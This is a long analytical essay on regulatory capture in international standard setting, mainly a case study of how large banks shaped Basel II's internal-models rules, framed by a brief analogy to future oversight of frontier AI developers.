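# Capture of International Standard Setting by Dominant Firms in Banking, Medicines and Food, and What It Implies for Frontier AI

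## The standard-setting bodies and the meaning of capture

Regulatory capture occurs when the influence of regulated firms makes rules meant for the public serve those firms at the public's expense. Economists first studied it within single countries, but over the past half-century many of the rules for banks, medicines, food and company accounts have come from international standard setters. Their standards do not have the force of a treaty, but governments write them into national law. Large firms comment on the drafts and, in some bodies, help write them. Critics accuse these firms of bending the standards in their own favour.

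The charge matters beyond those four sectors. Under international rules for frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, regulators would oversee a few very large firms that understand the technology better than the regulators do. Bank supervisors and medicines regulators have been in that position for decades, and their rules have a record long enough to study.

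### Who sits and who decides

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision sets the international standards for bank capital known as Basel I, II and III. It has 45 members from 28 jurisdictions, according to its *Organisation and governance* page. All are central banks or bank supervisors, and no commercial bank has a seat. Until 2009 the members came only from the Group of Ten rich economies, Luxembourg and Spain, so a fairly narrow group wrote Basel I and Basel II.

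Under the Basel Committee's *Charter*, members decide by consensus and send major decisions to a higher group of central bank governors and heads of supervision for endorsement. Consensus in such bodies ordinarily means that no member sustains an objection, which is harder to reach than a majority but easier than a unanimous vote. One determined member can therefore hold up a text, so a bank that persuades a single government can, in principle, gain influence over all the others. Banks can also write to the committee directly. It invites comments on every draft standard, normally for 90 days, and publishes them unless the sender asks for confidentiality.

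The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which writes guidelines for testing medicines, admits industry as a member. Regulators and drug-makers' associations from the European Union, the United States and Japan founded it in 1990. Lindström-Gommers, who then chaired the council's assembly, explained in *ICH Reform* (2016) that members decide by consensus, and that only regulators may vote on a guideline if consensus fails. The industry associations can vote on some other matters. They also appoint experts to the working groups that draft the guidelines, and they sit on the management committee that recommends new topics. The ICH (2021) accurately described its structure as giving regulators the final say, but that description leaves out industry's part in the earlier steps.

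The Codex Alimentarius Commission, which sets international food standards, was created jointly by two United Nations agencies, the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and the World Health Organization (WHO). Any member state of either agency may join. Afonso Pereira (2008), in *Why Would International Administrative Activity Be Any Less Legitimate?*, counted 157 international non-governmental organisations with observer status, a category that includes trade associations as well as consumer groups. Observers may speak and submit papers but not vote. Governments normally settle a standard by consensus and tend to demand a vote only on politically sensitive subjects. Afonso Pereira writes that the specialised committees have already dealt with the controversial points by the time a standard reaches the full commission.

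Unlike the other three bodies, the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB) has no seats for governments. The trustees of a private foundation appoint its members, who are accounting specialists drawn from audit firms, companies, investors and regulators. Members vote as individuals, and a new standard needs more than a bare majority.

### How rules without legal force come to bind

None of the four can order a government to do anything. The Basel charter states that the committee has no supranational authority and that its decisions have no legal force. Members instead commit to put the standards into domestic law or regulation by an agreed date and to submit to reviews of whether they have done so. The European Union, for example, implements the standards through its own capital legislation. Many countries outside the committee adopt them too, as *Basel Committee on Banking Supervision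 in the postcrisis international governance* notes.

The ICH works in much the same way, with regulators adopting its guidelines. Its regulatory members commit to applying the guidelines they have agreed. According to the European Medicines Agency (EMA) page *International Council on Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Registration of Pharmaceuticals*, the agency's committee for human medicines issues each finished text as a European guideline. A company that wants a drug approved then has a strong reason to follow it, because the same regulators will judge the application.

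Accounting standards take a more formal route into law. Since 2005 the EU has required listed companies to use international standards in their group accounts, but only those that it has endorsed. The European Commission takes advice from a technical body, representatives of the member states vote, and the text becomes EU law if neither the Parliament nor the Council objects. Because the EU can decline to endorse a standard, or part of one, European governments can put pressure on the board that writes the standards, even though they have no seat on it.

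Codex standards get their force from trade law. The World Trade Organization's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health measures, the SPS agreement, treats them as the international benchmark. A national food rule that conforms to Codex is presumed legal. A stricter rule needs a scientific justification, and an exporting country can challenge it before a WTO panel. Afonso Pereira argues that the WTO's Appellate Body has interpreted the agreement in a way that makes stricter national rules virtually impossible. That is a strong claim, since the agreement expressly lets a government go further than Codex where a risk assessment supports it, although the burden of justifying the stricter rule still falls on that government.

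A weak standard has different effects in banking and in food. Basel standards are minimums, so a country that thinks them too lax can require more capital from its banks without breaking any rule, though its banks will complain that this puts them at a disadvantage to foreign competitors. A Codex standard works more like a ceiling, because an exporter can cite a lenient limit against any importing country that wants a tighter one.

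### Bank capital in one loan

Much of the evidence on capture concerns bank capital, which is mainly shareholders' money, as distinct from deposits and other borrowing that a bank must repay. Losses fall on capital first. Weber (2010) explains in *New Governance, Financial Regulation, and Challenges to Legitimacy* that capital requirements protect the public, because when banks fail, taxpayers may have to pay for rescues and the damage spreads to the rest of the economy.

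Basel I, agreed in 1988, required banks to hold capital of at least 8% of their risk-weighted assets. An asset's risk weight is the percentage of its value that counts toward this requirement. Corporate loans had a weight of 100%, and bonds of rich-country governments had a weight of zero. A bank lending 100 million to a company therefore needed 8 million of capital and could borrow the other 92 million. If the bank could use its own risk estimates instead, and its model gave the loan a weight of 50%, only 50 million would count and the bank would need 4 million of capital.

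The borrower is the same in both cases. If it defaults and the bank loses 6 million, a bank that held 8 million against the loan still has 2 million left, while a bank that held 4 million is 2 million short. If the loan instead earns 800,000 a year, the first bank's shareholders make 10% on their money and the second bank's make 20%, minus the interest on the extra 4 million it borrowed. *From failure to failure* (Lall 2012), a study of the politics behind Basel II and III, points out that for a bank with a very large balance sheet, a tiny percentage cut in required capital can be worth billions of dollars.

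The internal models approach lets banks use their own estimates of risk. For loans it is called the internal ratings-based (IRB) approach, which Basel II introduced in 2004. Under the advanced version, a bank estimates, among other things, how likely each borrower is to default and how much the bank would lose if they did, and a formula turns these estimates into a risk weight. Smaller banks without the resources for such models stayed on a standardised approach, which tied risk weights to credit agency ratings.

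There was a reasonable case for the change. Basel I required the same capital for a loan to a blue-chip company as for a retail customer's overdraft, so a bank could raise its returns by moving into riskier assets within a category without holding more capital. The objection is just as clear, because a bank that estimates its own risk loses money when its estimate is high.

### From Stigler to Mattli and Woods

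*The Theory of Economic Regulation*, a 1971 article by the Chicago economist George Stigler, is the classic statement of the private-interest theory of regulation. It treats regulation as something an industry demands and politicians supply, whereas the older view held that governments regulate to correct market failures. The industry may want subsidies, barriers to new competitors, curbs on substitutes or help in fixing prices, and it offers votes and money in return. It tends to win because each firm gains a great deal, while the cost to each member of the public is so small that few find the issue worth learning about.

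That account includes two kinds of benefit to firms, and the later evidence contains both. A firm may want a weaker rule, or an incumbent (a large firm already established in the market) may want a demanding rule that smaller rivals cannot meet. An option to use internal models that only big banks can afford partly serves both aims.

Stigler's theory has trouble explaining cases in which industry loses. In 2009 the political scientists Walter Mattli and Ngaire Woods set out the conditions under which global rule-making serves narrow interests or the common interest, in a scheme that Lall summarises. The supply side is the forum that makes the rule, which may be open, with due process, several points of entry and some oversight, or exclusive and secretive. Mattli and Woods hold that an open forum is not enough, although lawyers often prescribe only transparency, because there must also be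 demand for better rules from people who will use the forum. The people whom the existing rules harm must know how capture affects them. They need public or private allies who can lend them expertise, money and organisation, and the coalition must share some idea of a better rule. If any of these conditions is missing, even an open forum will probably end in capture.

Lall accepts most of this but objects that it leaves out timing. He argues that the rules reflect the preferences of whoever reaches the decision-makers first, usually large international banks. An open consultation on a finished draft may then come too late to matter. If he is right, we learn little from counting the consumer groups that answered a consultation, and more from finding out who was talking to the drafters a year earlier.

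### A test for influence

All of these theories need a way to tell influence from access, because rule-makers can hear a firm without changing the rule in response. *When Does Finance Win?* (Commain, 2022), a doctoral thesis on lobbying over Basel III, requires three things to establish influence: the rule shifted between the first proposal and the final text, the shift went in the direction the firm wanted, and the firm's lobbying caused it. Meeting only the first two conditions counts as lobbying success but not as influence.

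Suppose a draft rule sets the weight on the loan in the earlier example at 100%, the banks ask for 50%, and the final rule sets it at 75%, so that required capital falls from 8 million to 6 million. The rule has moved towards the banks' position, but whether the banks influenced it depends on why the supervisors changed it. They may have given way to the banks' letters, received new loss data, or responded to a finance ministry that feared a squeeze on lending no bank had mentioned. Commain calls a firm lucky if it gets what it wanted without having caused it. Some political scientists think the word is too generous to banks, since governments that need investment will often anticipate what banks want without being asked.

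Commain explicitly limits the test to decisions on changes already proposed, so it misses power over what gets onto the agenda. It also misses influence on the drafters before the first draft, which is where Lall expects to find it. If the banks have already talked the drafters down to 75%, the draft and the final text match and the test shows no shift.

Capture is also more than influence. Firms sometimes persuade regulators to correct a real mistake, and the public benefits. To establish capture, one has to show that the public ended up worse off, which requires some view of what the rule should have been.

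### Rival explanations and the evidence that can separate them

Regulators may simply have believed in the rule. Many supervisors in the 1990s thought that modern models measured risk better than any table of fixed weights. Firms can shape such beliefs without making a request, through shared training, shared careers and the prestige of the industry. The legal scholar James Kwak calls this cultural capture, which is hard to prove and perhaps harder to rule out.

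Another explanation is state interest. Duncan Wood, writing in 2005, attributed the Basel Committee's main outcomes to the power of the United States and its wish to protect its own banks. Lall replies that Congress attacked American regulators for putting the country's regional banks at a disadvantage under Basel II, and that the accord favoured large international banks wherever they were based. This is evidence against American dominance, but weaker evidence against the possibility that several governments on the committee each protect a national champion, a large domestic firm whose interests they defend abroad. In that case the firm's influence and the state's interest may act through the same official, and only evidence of what passed between the firm and the government can distinguish the two.

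Standard setters also need industry's knowledge. Weber reads the use of banks' internal models as a credible attempt to close the gap between what banks knew about their own risks and what supervisors could find out. He also concludes that it exposed supervisors to capture, both outright and in softer forms. Both can be true, so proof that regulators relied on firms for expertise does not show whether they were captured.

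Documents and interviews are the best evidence of cause, because they let a researcher follow a single decision from a firm's request to the final text. But lobbyists have reason to exaggerate their influence, officials have reason to deny it, memories fade, and one case may be unlike the next. Comparisons of many lobbying attempts can establish how often firms get their way and under what conditions. They are weaker evidence of why, since luck could also produce a correlation between requests and results. Leaked positions of national regulators show what each government wanted in private, but not who had persuaded it. Data on banks' balance sheets can show what a rule did and who gained, which helps in judging whether the public lost, but not how the rule came about. Membership records, rule texts and attendance counts establish access and formal power. Recorded votes also show which side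 each government took, at least where the ballot was not secret.

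## Documents and interviews on how internal models entered Basel II

The decision to let banks estimate their own risk is better documented than most disputed international rules. Lall studied it by process tracing, which means working out the steps a theory predicts between a cause and its supposed effect, then looking for evidence that those steps happened. He used Basel Committee papers, lobby groups' reports and letters, newspaper articles and, for Basel II, seven interviews, five of them with people who had sat on the committee.

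Blom's doctoral thesis, *Banking on the public* (2011), covers the same events using a separate set of interviews, mostly off the record. Some date from the 1990s, before the outcome was known, whereas Lall did his in the winter of 2008–09, a few months after Lehman Brothers collapsed, when few people wanted credit for Basel II. Blom reports that the thesis interviews largely agree with two earlier histories, one by Duncan Wood and the other Daniel Tarullo's *Banking on Basel* (2008). Tarullo was a law professor who later joined the Federal Reserve Board.

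### Market risk, 1993 to 1996

Banks first won permission to use their own models for market risk, the risk that securities they hold will fall in price. Basel I covered only credit risk, the risk that a borrower defaults. After governments deregulated interest rates and lifted capital controls, banks became more exposed to price swings, and in 1993 the committee proposed an extra capital charge to cover this risk. Every bank would calculate the charge by the same method, using features of each holding such as its maturity, credit rating and type of borrower. According to Blom, the proposal closely mirrored rules that the European Community had agreed the year before.

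The Institute of International Finance (IIF), the association of the world's largest banks, objected that the method ignored the most sophisticated techniques already in use, by which it meant value-at-risk (VaR) models. These estimate how much a portfolio could lose over a given period. If a bank's one-day 99% VaR is 10 million, it expects to lose more than 10 million on only one trading day in a hundred. In April 1995 the committee issued a paper recognising these models, and in 1996 it allowed banks to use them, within what Blom calls strict limits.

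The committee had reason to hesitate. It had compared the capital charges that different models produced for the same trading portfolio, and Lall reports that they still differed widely after the committee controlled for the apparent causes.

Lall attributes the change partly to a private conversation. In March 1995 the committee's chairman, Tommaso Padoa-Schioppa of the Bank of Italy, met Charles Dallara, the IIF's managing director and a close associate, at a social occasion. The two agreed to start an informal, strictly confidential discussion between banks and supervisors. Lall's source is Oliver Page, a former British member of the committee. Lall writes in the 2012 article that the committee began to consider VaR models seriously only after this dialogue began.

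The dates make that doubtful. Only a few weeks separate the meeting from the April paper, and Lall had written in *Why Basel II Failed and Why Any Basel III is Doomed* (2009) that the committee investigated the models throughout 1994. In *Reforming Global Banking Standards*, a chapter he wrote between the two, he links the dialogue to the final rules of 1996, which fits the dates better. The confidential talks may well have shaped the details, but by then the banks had probably won acceptance of internal models in principle, either through the IIF's written objections of 1993 or because supervisors found the models convincing.

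In December 1998 the International Monetary Fund warned that VaR models did not adequately account for extreme events. Early in 1999, as the committee was drafting Basel II, the American bank Bankers Trust reported that its trading losses had exceeded its one-day 99% VaR on five days in a single quarter, when it should have expected less than one such day. Lall writes that nobody on the committee questioned the models' continued use, but it is unclear how he could be sure, since he also notes that the committee kept no public record of its discussions.

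### The case for reopening Basel I

Credit risk mattered far more, because most of the capital banks had to hold was for loans. It also posed a problem for supervisors themselves. Under Basel I a bank could securitise a pool of loans by selling it to a separate vehicle, which issued bonds to pay for it. This removed the loans from the bank's balance sheet and ended the capital requirement on them, although the bank often kept much of the risk by promising to support the vehicle.

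Blom cites a Federal Reserve researcher who found that by March 1998 the ten largest American banks had securitised non-mortgage loans equal to more than a quarter of their risk-weighted loans. A committee working group concluded in 1999 that such avoidance was large and growing rapidly. One official told Blom that the banks' new risk tools gave them "a nice toolkit to also arbitrage the hell out of Basel I".

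Supervisors therefore had good reason to want rules that followed risk more closely, regardless of what the banks asked for. Weber finds a further reason in regulators' belief in the 1990s that banks needed complex new products to compete and that the new models would keep the added risk in check. These reasons did not require supervisors to let banks estimate risk themselves, since finer categories or ratings from outside agencies would also have followed risk more closely than Basel I did.

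The IIF pressed early for the use of banks' own estimates. Lall dates its report on credit risk to November 1997 and Blom to 1998, but both place it before the committee decided to reopen the accord. The Group of Thirty, an association of senior financiers, had called for internal models in 1997. Officials at first resisted the claim that the group had a ready-made solution, though they accepted its broader premises.

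In February 1998 Tom de Swaan, the Dutch central banker who then chaired the committee, said that the new techniques deserved careful study but that "formidable obstacles" remained. His successor in June was William McDonough of the New York Federal Reserve, which had been one of the main proponents of model-based rules. In July, at its first meeting under McDonough, the committee decided to negotiate a new accord. Several insiders told Blom that the change of chairman was significant.

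Central bank researchers were less enthusiastic. In September 1998, at the conference where the committee announced its review, Bank of England economists presented a study that found "significant hurdles" to using banks' internal ratings, because outsiders could not easily see how the banks arrived at them. Two Federal Reserve economists found that the rating systems of large American banks were much less advanced than assumed.

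### From a few paragraphs to a full approach

The committee published its first draft in June 1999. The draft aimed to keep at least the current overall level of capital in the banking system, enhance competitive equality, and cover risks more comprehensively. Its main proposal tied risk weights to borrowers' ratings from agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's. Internal ratings received only a few paragraphs, as an option for "some sophisticated banks". Blom notes that the draft nevertheless promised further steps towards using them, although many officials thought the idea needed far more study. The Swiss supervisors apparently did not believe in using models in regulation at all, but inside the committee they seem to have argued for higher capital requirements and not against the models.

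Lall concentrates on the following eighteen months. The IIF had set up a steering committee to advise on the new accord. In February 2000 the IIF and the International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), the trade body for the derivatives industry, published a report defending banks' credit models as robust. The IIF's chairman, Sir John Bond, publicly called for the Basel Committee to recognise internal ratings. By the middle of 2000, according to Lall's interview with McDonough, every member of the Basel Committee had come to support this, and its working group on credit risk had begun informal work with the IIF on writing internal ratings into the accord.

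Blom reports that the big rating agencies, like the IIF, lobbied for internal ratings. They were wary of the role that the first draft gave them, because official status for ratings might attract new competitors. Their lobbying left the committee's original proposal with few defenders in the industry.

The second draft, published in January 2001, contained the full internal ratings-based (IRB) approach. Alongside the advanced version, it offered a foundation version in which a bank would estimate only each borrower's likelihood of default and supervisors would set the other inputs. The IIF's steering committee welcomed this as one of seven areas in which the Basel Committee had adopted the IIF's recommendations. The Basel Committee acknowledged in the draft that work with industry associations had been "essential" to developing the approach, and an IIF representative told Blom that the committee's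 secretariat had asked the private sector for help.

Blom also notes that the committee's aims changed. In the 2001 draft, the committee promised to maintain the overall level of capital only for banks on the standardised approach, while banks on the advanced approach could cut their requirement by up to 10% in the first two years. Lall's 2009 paper adds that none of the three original aims appeared in the final accord of 2004, which listed new ones, such as giving banks an incentive to adopt the advanced approaches. This is some of the firmest evidence in the case because it comes from published texts rather than from memory. The original aims also provide a standard for judging whether the public lost, since they set out what the committee thought a good rule would achieve. The texts do not show why the committee dropped them.

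### Objections after the second draft

Smaller banks began objecting when the 2001 draft appeared. America's Community Bankers, a trade group, complained that the accord would benefit only the most complex international banks and impose a cumbersome and expensive scheme on the rest. Midwest Bank, an American regional lender, protested that the few banks that qualified for the advanced approach would hold less capital against the same assets than the other 99% of the country's institutions. An association of Japanese regional banks raised similar concerns.

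Several developing countries objected as well. The Reserve Bank of India expected a "significant increase" in capital charges for banks that could not qualify for internal ratings. The People's Bank of China wrote that the proposals basically served large and complex banks in the Group of Ten countries, and the Banking Council of South Africa warned that smaller banks might be unable to afford the necessary systems. An observer from the International Monetary Fund told Lall in an interview that, at a closed meeting in Cape Town in 2002, McDonough accused five developing countries of trying to "derail the whole process" after they complained.

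Lall argues that all of them came too late, because supervisors and banks had by then invested too much in the advanced approach to abandon it. His best evidence is an interview with Christopher Cole of the Independent Community Bankers of America. In the two later versions of Lall's paper, Cole says that by the time his members got involved, the modelling approach was "already set in stone". In the 2009 version, the same interviewee says it was "already seen as the way to go". The difference matters because Lall's theory requires the approach to have become nearly irreversible, and an approach that people merely prefer can still change.

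He also states that the committee made only minor changes to its credit-risk rules between the 2001 draft and the final accord, but Blom describes several larger ones. Few small and medium-sized firms in Germany or Japan had credit ratings, and German politicians feared that the new rules would make loans to these firms more expensive. During an election campaign, Chancellor Gerhard Schröder said he would veto any European directive that raised their borrowing costs. In July 2002 the committee agreed to lower the capital required for loans to smaller firms. Griffith-Jones and Persaud (2003), in *The Political Economy of Basle II and Implications for Emerging Economies*, put the average cut at about 10%, relative to large companies, for borrowers with annual sales below 50 million euros.

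Blom found that associations of Germany's small firms began writing to the committee only after the third draft, when the firms had already won their concession. Their government had a seat on the committee and a veto in Brussels, whereas India and South Africa had neither. Griffith-Jones and Persaud point out that the committee justified the concession on the ground that small firms are less likely than large ones to default at the same time. The two had statistical evidence that lending to a mix of rich and developing countries also spreads risk, yet developing countries received no matching allowance. This comparison suggests that having a seat on the committee mattered at least as much as lobbying early.

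The public consultation did little to widen the range of participants. Private financial firms and their associations sent 70% of the 257 responses to the second draft that Blom classified, and 66% of the 186 to the third. Private companies outside finance sent 3% and 4%. A community group from the Bronx also responded, warning the committee about subprime mortgages in July 2003.

### Derivatives and securitised loans

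Two narrower changes come closer to meeting Commain's test for influence, because there is some evidence that the lobbying caused them. The first concerned credit derivatives, contracts in which one party pays another to take on the risk that a borrower will default. The committee had proposed a specific capital charge, known as the "w factor", for the risks of these contracts. ISDA argued that losses on the contracts had been minimal and that they were legally enforceable. The committee dropped the charge in September 2001, although some of its members had earlier expressed concern that certain derivatives concentrated risk.

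A former committee member from the US Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, the agency that insures bank deposits, told Lall, "We went too far on capital relief for the trading book." The official said the industry had convinced the committee that instruments such as credit derivatives were easier to sell and less prone to loss than they turned out to be, and added, "But in good times, it's hard to go against the banks." The official described both persuasion and pressure, so the interview supports more than one theory. It also took place in January 2009, when it was convenient to blame the industry.

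The other change concerned the bonds issued in a securitisation. The vehicle that holds the loans usually issues these bonds in layers, or tranches. Losses on the loans fall on the lowest tranche first, so the top one can earn an AAA rating even if many of the loans are poor. In 1999 the committee proposed a single scale of risk weights for all banks. The European Securitisation Forum, an industry body, called the weights for banks on the advanced approach "excessive" and argued that they should never exceed those for ordinary corporate debt with the same rating. The IIF backed the forum. The committee nearly halved the weights, then cut them again over the next two years after consulting the industry. The change worked out as follows for a holding of 100 million at the basic 8% requirement.

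| Rating of the bond | Risk weight in the 1999 draft | Capital needed | Risk weight for large banks in 2004 | Capital needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAA | 20% | 1.6 million | 7% | 0.56 million |
| AA | 20% | 1.6 million | 8% | 0.64 million |
| A | 50% | 4 million | 12% | 0.96 million |
| BBB+ | 100% | 8 million | 35% | 2.8 million |
| BB | 150% | 12 million | 60% | 4.8 million |

The 2004 weights in the table applied only to the most senior tranches held by banks using internal ratings. Banks on the standardised approach kept the weights of the 1999 draft, so a small bank needed almost three times as much capital as a large one to hold the same AAA bond. Highly rated tranches later produced some of the largest losses of the financial crisis.

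The forum's argument had some merit, since a rating is supposed to mean the same thing whatever the borrower. The committee also had technical grounds for some of the later cuts, for example that a pool of many small loans is safer than a pool of a few large ones. Lall says the committee's specialists had apparently overlooked such features until the industry raised them. This is fairly strong evidence of causation, because the industry supplied both the request and the reason for granting it.

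### Early access as an explanation

Lall explains the whole pattern by timing. Early choices in rule-making tend to reinforce themselves, because each further investment in a policy makes it harder to abandon. Those who know what the drafters are planning arrive first, and Lall argues that large banks knew through personal ties.

Lall documents several such ties. Peter Cooke of the Bank of England, who chaired the committee from 1977 to 1988, co-founded the IIF in 1983. McDonough had worked for 22 years at the First National Bank of Chicago and was a close friend of Dallara's. Lall maintains that these ties, and the information that came with them, mattered more than money. His evidence is that the five American banks with the most influence on the accord held only 36% of US deposits. This argument is weak, because the figure comes from 2008, four years after the accord, and five banks holding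 more than a third of the country's deposits can hardly have been short of resources.

In Lall's theory, arriving early matters only where nobody can easily undo the deal afterwards. Legislators usually had to endorse what the committee agreed, but he argues that capital rules were too technical for them to exercise real control. Where a well-informed legislature can reject an agreement, he expects latecomers to recover their influence.

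The sequence for internal ratings fits his account well. The IIF made its proposal before the committee reopened the accord, worked with the drafters before the 2001 text appeared, and met organised opposition only afterwards. The 2012 article says the IIF set up its steering committee before negotiations began, but the two earlier versions date it to June 1999, the month of the first draft. The order of events holds even with the later date, because the IIF's report came before then.

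Lall's account fits derivatives and securitisation less well. ISDA and the securitisation forum won their changes in 2001, the same year that India, South Africa and the community banks sent in their objections. Lall describes ISDA and the forum as early arrivals that worked closely with the drafting groups, which may be right. But their requests were also easier to grant, because they wanted lower numbers within a framework the committee had already chosen, while the small banks and developing countries objected to the framework itself.

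### What the banks asked for and did not get

Lall's chapter claims that the final accord incorporated all of the large banks' recommendations. But Tarullo (2006) testified to the US Senate's banking committee that large banks, as a group, had not been proponents of the advanced approach. He said many of them had urged the Basel Committee in 1998 to let their own credit models determine minimum capital, and it had refused, citing unreliable data and the difficulty of validating the models. The IRB approach appeared to be the Basel Committee's compromise.

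The two systems differ in who controls the result. With a full credit model, which the banks wanted, the bank estimates the losses on its whole loan portfolio, including the chance that many borrowers default together, and the model's output is the capital requirement. Under the IRB approach, supervisors write the formula, which fixes how strongly defaults move together. That matters a great deal in a recession. Tarullo described the approach as a credit risk model that supervisors had created from scratch and would impose on the banks.

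He may overstate how far the result was from what the banks wanted, given how warmly the IIF received the 2001 draft. Most likely the banks lost their first choice and were content with their second. Under Commain's test the rule still moved towards them, but they had less than the complete control that "capture" suggests.

Not all large banks supported the draft accord. In Institutional Investor's *Basel under threat*, Hugo Banziger, chief credit officer of Deutsche Bank, called it "dangerous to the banking system" and said that his bank would not accept it in that form. One objection was that it would require more capital. A trial calculation in 2001 showed that the draft would raise total required capital at large, diversified banks by 24% under the foundation version and by 5% under the advanced one. The committee then recalibrated the rules, and later official studies forecast that required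 capital would fall for banks on the advanced approach.

Part of the increase came from a new charge for operational risk, which covers losses from events such as fraud and earthquakes. Supervisors were thinking of Barings, the British bank that a single trader bankrupted in 1995. Banks fiercely opposed the charge, saying that they already managed such risks as part of their normal business. The committee kept it, which counts against a simple story of capture. But the version in the third draft required very little capital, and banks could easily get round it. One insider gave Blom a second-hand account that the charge was a concession to European supervisors who worried that internal ratings would let capital fall too far.

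Lall's summary table of Basel II compares proposals, requests and outcomes in four areas, and the banks won in all of them: internal ratings, derivatives, market risk and securitisation. It omits operational risk and the full credit models that the committee turned down, so a reader relying on it would overestimate how often the banks succeeded.

### American power and domestic bargaining

Wood's explanation starts with governments. It is hard to dispute for Basel I, because the United States and Britain first reached a bilateral agreement and threatened to exclude other countries' banks from their markets. For Basel II, the strongest version centers on the New York Federal Reserve. In a presentation, Herring (2007) dated the initiative to McDonough's chairmanship and gave American authorities a leading role in developing the accord. American authorities also protected American interests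 on specific points. A high risk weight for credit card debt would have hurt American banks, which hold a lot of it, and the issue threatened to prevent an agreement. In 2002 the committee decided that capital need cover only unexpected losses, which kept most of that debt out of the capital requirement.

Lall's reply about Congress and the regional banks shows that the United States was divided, but not that the New York Fed lacked power or served anyone other than the largest American banks. Other countries' successes are better evidence against Wood. Germany, with French and Spanish support, resisted the United States, Britain and Italy over the treatment of mortgages, held up the first draft for several months and secured room for national exceptions. It then won again on the treatment of small firms. American officials had more influence than anyone else over whether and when to revise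 the accord, but they could not dictate its contents.

A different account, which Lall associates with Edward Kane, Ethan Kapstein and Tarullo, uses the political scientist Robert Putnam's model of diplomacy as a two-level game. Negotiators bargain with each other abroad while considering what groups at home will accept. They can agree only on terms acceptable to the groups at home on every side, so a government that can point to serious domestic opposition may extract concessions. Schröder's veto threat fits this model closely. The US Congress also had some influence. It objected to the possible fall in bank capital and at one point threatened to stop implementation, and American regulators said in 2003 that they would apply the accord only to about the 20 largest banks.

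Against this, Lall argues that a two-level game should produce a deal that satisfies a broad coalition, whereas Basel II favoured large international banks over everyone else. He adds that unelected regulators made the agreement without any meaningful ratification. He is right about internal ratings, since no government with a veto tried to stop them. But domestic politics did change the committee's text on loans to small firms and on credit cards. His theory could accommodate this if he applied his ratification condition to each issue separately. German voters could understand higher borrowing costs for small firms, whereas very few people outside the banks could have judged whether an internal rating was too generous.

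### Pressure, persuasion and shared belief

The hardest alternative to exclude is that supervisors would have chosen internal ratings without any lobbying. Process tracing can establish that the IIF asked first and the committee agreed later, but not what the committee would have done without the IIF. Supervisors knew that Basel I was failing, the New York Fed already favoured models, and the committee had accepted VaR for market risk. Any of these could have led the committee to adopt internal ratings, perhaps more slowly.

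Blom suggests that something like groupthink took hold, with members reluctant to voice their doubts. The behaviour of the Swiss supervisors fits this, as does the response to outside criticism. Academic critics had already warned that the statistical relationships behind internal models break down in a crisis when Jón Daníelsson of the London School of Economics sent a letter in response to the 2001 draft, pointing out the dangers of basing rules on such models. The negotiations continued undisturbed.

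Griffith-Jones and Persaud describe this as the most complete form of capture, a "capture of minds" in which bankers know more than their regulators, pay for better studies and eventually persuade them. Because it leaves no trace of a request or a threat, they propose to look for it in the results, by asking whether the rules address the failures that justify regulating banks. In their view, good rules would be toughest on the largest banks, whose collapse does the most damage, but Basel II gave those banks lower capital requirements. They concede that "we may never know" whether the banks captured the committee. The mismatch is real, but their method cannot show whether capture or honest error produced it.

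The Basel Committee's private discussions might show how it came to accept internal ratings between June 1999 and the middle of 2000, but it published no minutes. Historians know what members said to one another in that period only from the few who have agreed to talk.

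## Comparisons of bank lobbying across many issues

Researchers who write the history of a single decision usually choose one that looked suspicious. Studying internal ratings because banks benefited from them can show how banks win, but not how often. To estimate how often, researchers have to collect lobbying attempts regardless of outcome.

Lall's article in the October 2012 issue of the *Review of International Political Economy* concludes that large international banks captured both Basel II and Basel III. In the same issue, Young (2012) studied the lobbying over Basel II in *Transnational regulatory capture?* and rejected this "all-or-nothing" picture.

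### Campaigns over Basel II

Young's evidence goes back to his doctoral thesis, *Private sector influence and the international political economy of banking regulation* (2010), which studied the campaigns that firms and their associations ran between 1998 and 2004 to shape the accord. Some crossed borders, and others ran within Canada, Germany, Japan, Britain or the United States. He traced the campaigns through primary sources, then compared them systematically and by regression.

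He found several important cases of influence, but influence depended heavily on circumstances, above all on whether businesses were in conflict with one another. The 2012 article, which draws on archives and interviews with participants, adds that lobbyists had unprecedented access to the rule-makers but did not always gain influence from it. The banks' defeats over full credit models and operational risk are consistent with this. Young also found that lobbyists' influence sometimes led to stricter rules.

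Conflict between businesses plausibly matters because regulators can play one side against the other. *Political Economy of Finance* (2020), an Oxford thesis on securities rules, argues that regulators gain bargaining power when the firms they regulate disagree about a proposal. But the small banks that opposed internal ratings still lost. If Lall is right that they objected too late, conflict probably helps a regulator only if it surfaces while the drafters can still change the proposal.

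A bank may also want a stricter rule abroad when it already faces one at home. *When Banks Lobby* (Chalmers 2017) tests this by examining which of more than 33,000 banks wrote to the Basel Committee between 2010 and 2014. Banks with tougher domestic rules were more likely to write, especially where the home country required more capital or restricted what banks could do. Chalmers concludes that they wanted their foreign competitors to face the same rules. However, the data show which banks wrote but not what they asked for. A bank with strict rules at home might equally have written in the hope that a lenient international standard would persuade its own government to relax them.

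The leverage ratio, a Basel III proposal to limit a bank's total assets relative to its capital, shows the limits of such support. Canada, Switzerland and the United States already had such ratios, so their banks had reason to want one applied to all banks. According to Lall, they did not back the proposal, because it was tougher than their existing rules. It also counted off-balance-sheet assets and did not let banks offset one derivatives position against another.

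### How fuzzy-set comparison works

Young used fuzzy-set qualitative comparative analysis, among other methods. It identifies combinations of conditions that nearly always accompany success, whereas a regression normally estimates how much each condition adds to the chance of success on average. The researcher scores every campaign from 0 to 1 on each condition, where 1 means the condition is fully present. The example below uses four invented campaigns and two conditions, a united industry and an inattentive public.

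| Campaign | Industry united | Public inattentive | Both together | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| D | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

A campaign's score for having both a united industry and an inattentive public is the lower of its scores for each, because a combination is present only as strongly as its weaker part. A condition is sufficient if campaigns that have it also succeed, meaning their success scores are at least as high as their scores on the condition. To measure how nearly this holds, the researcher takes the lower of each campaign's success and condition scores, adds these up, and divides by the sum of the condition scores. A united industry gets 1.4 divided by 2.3, or 0.61, an inattentive public gets 0.65, and the two together get 0.87. Researchers commonly look for about 0.8, so only the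 combination passes.

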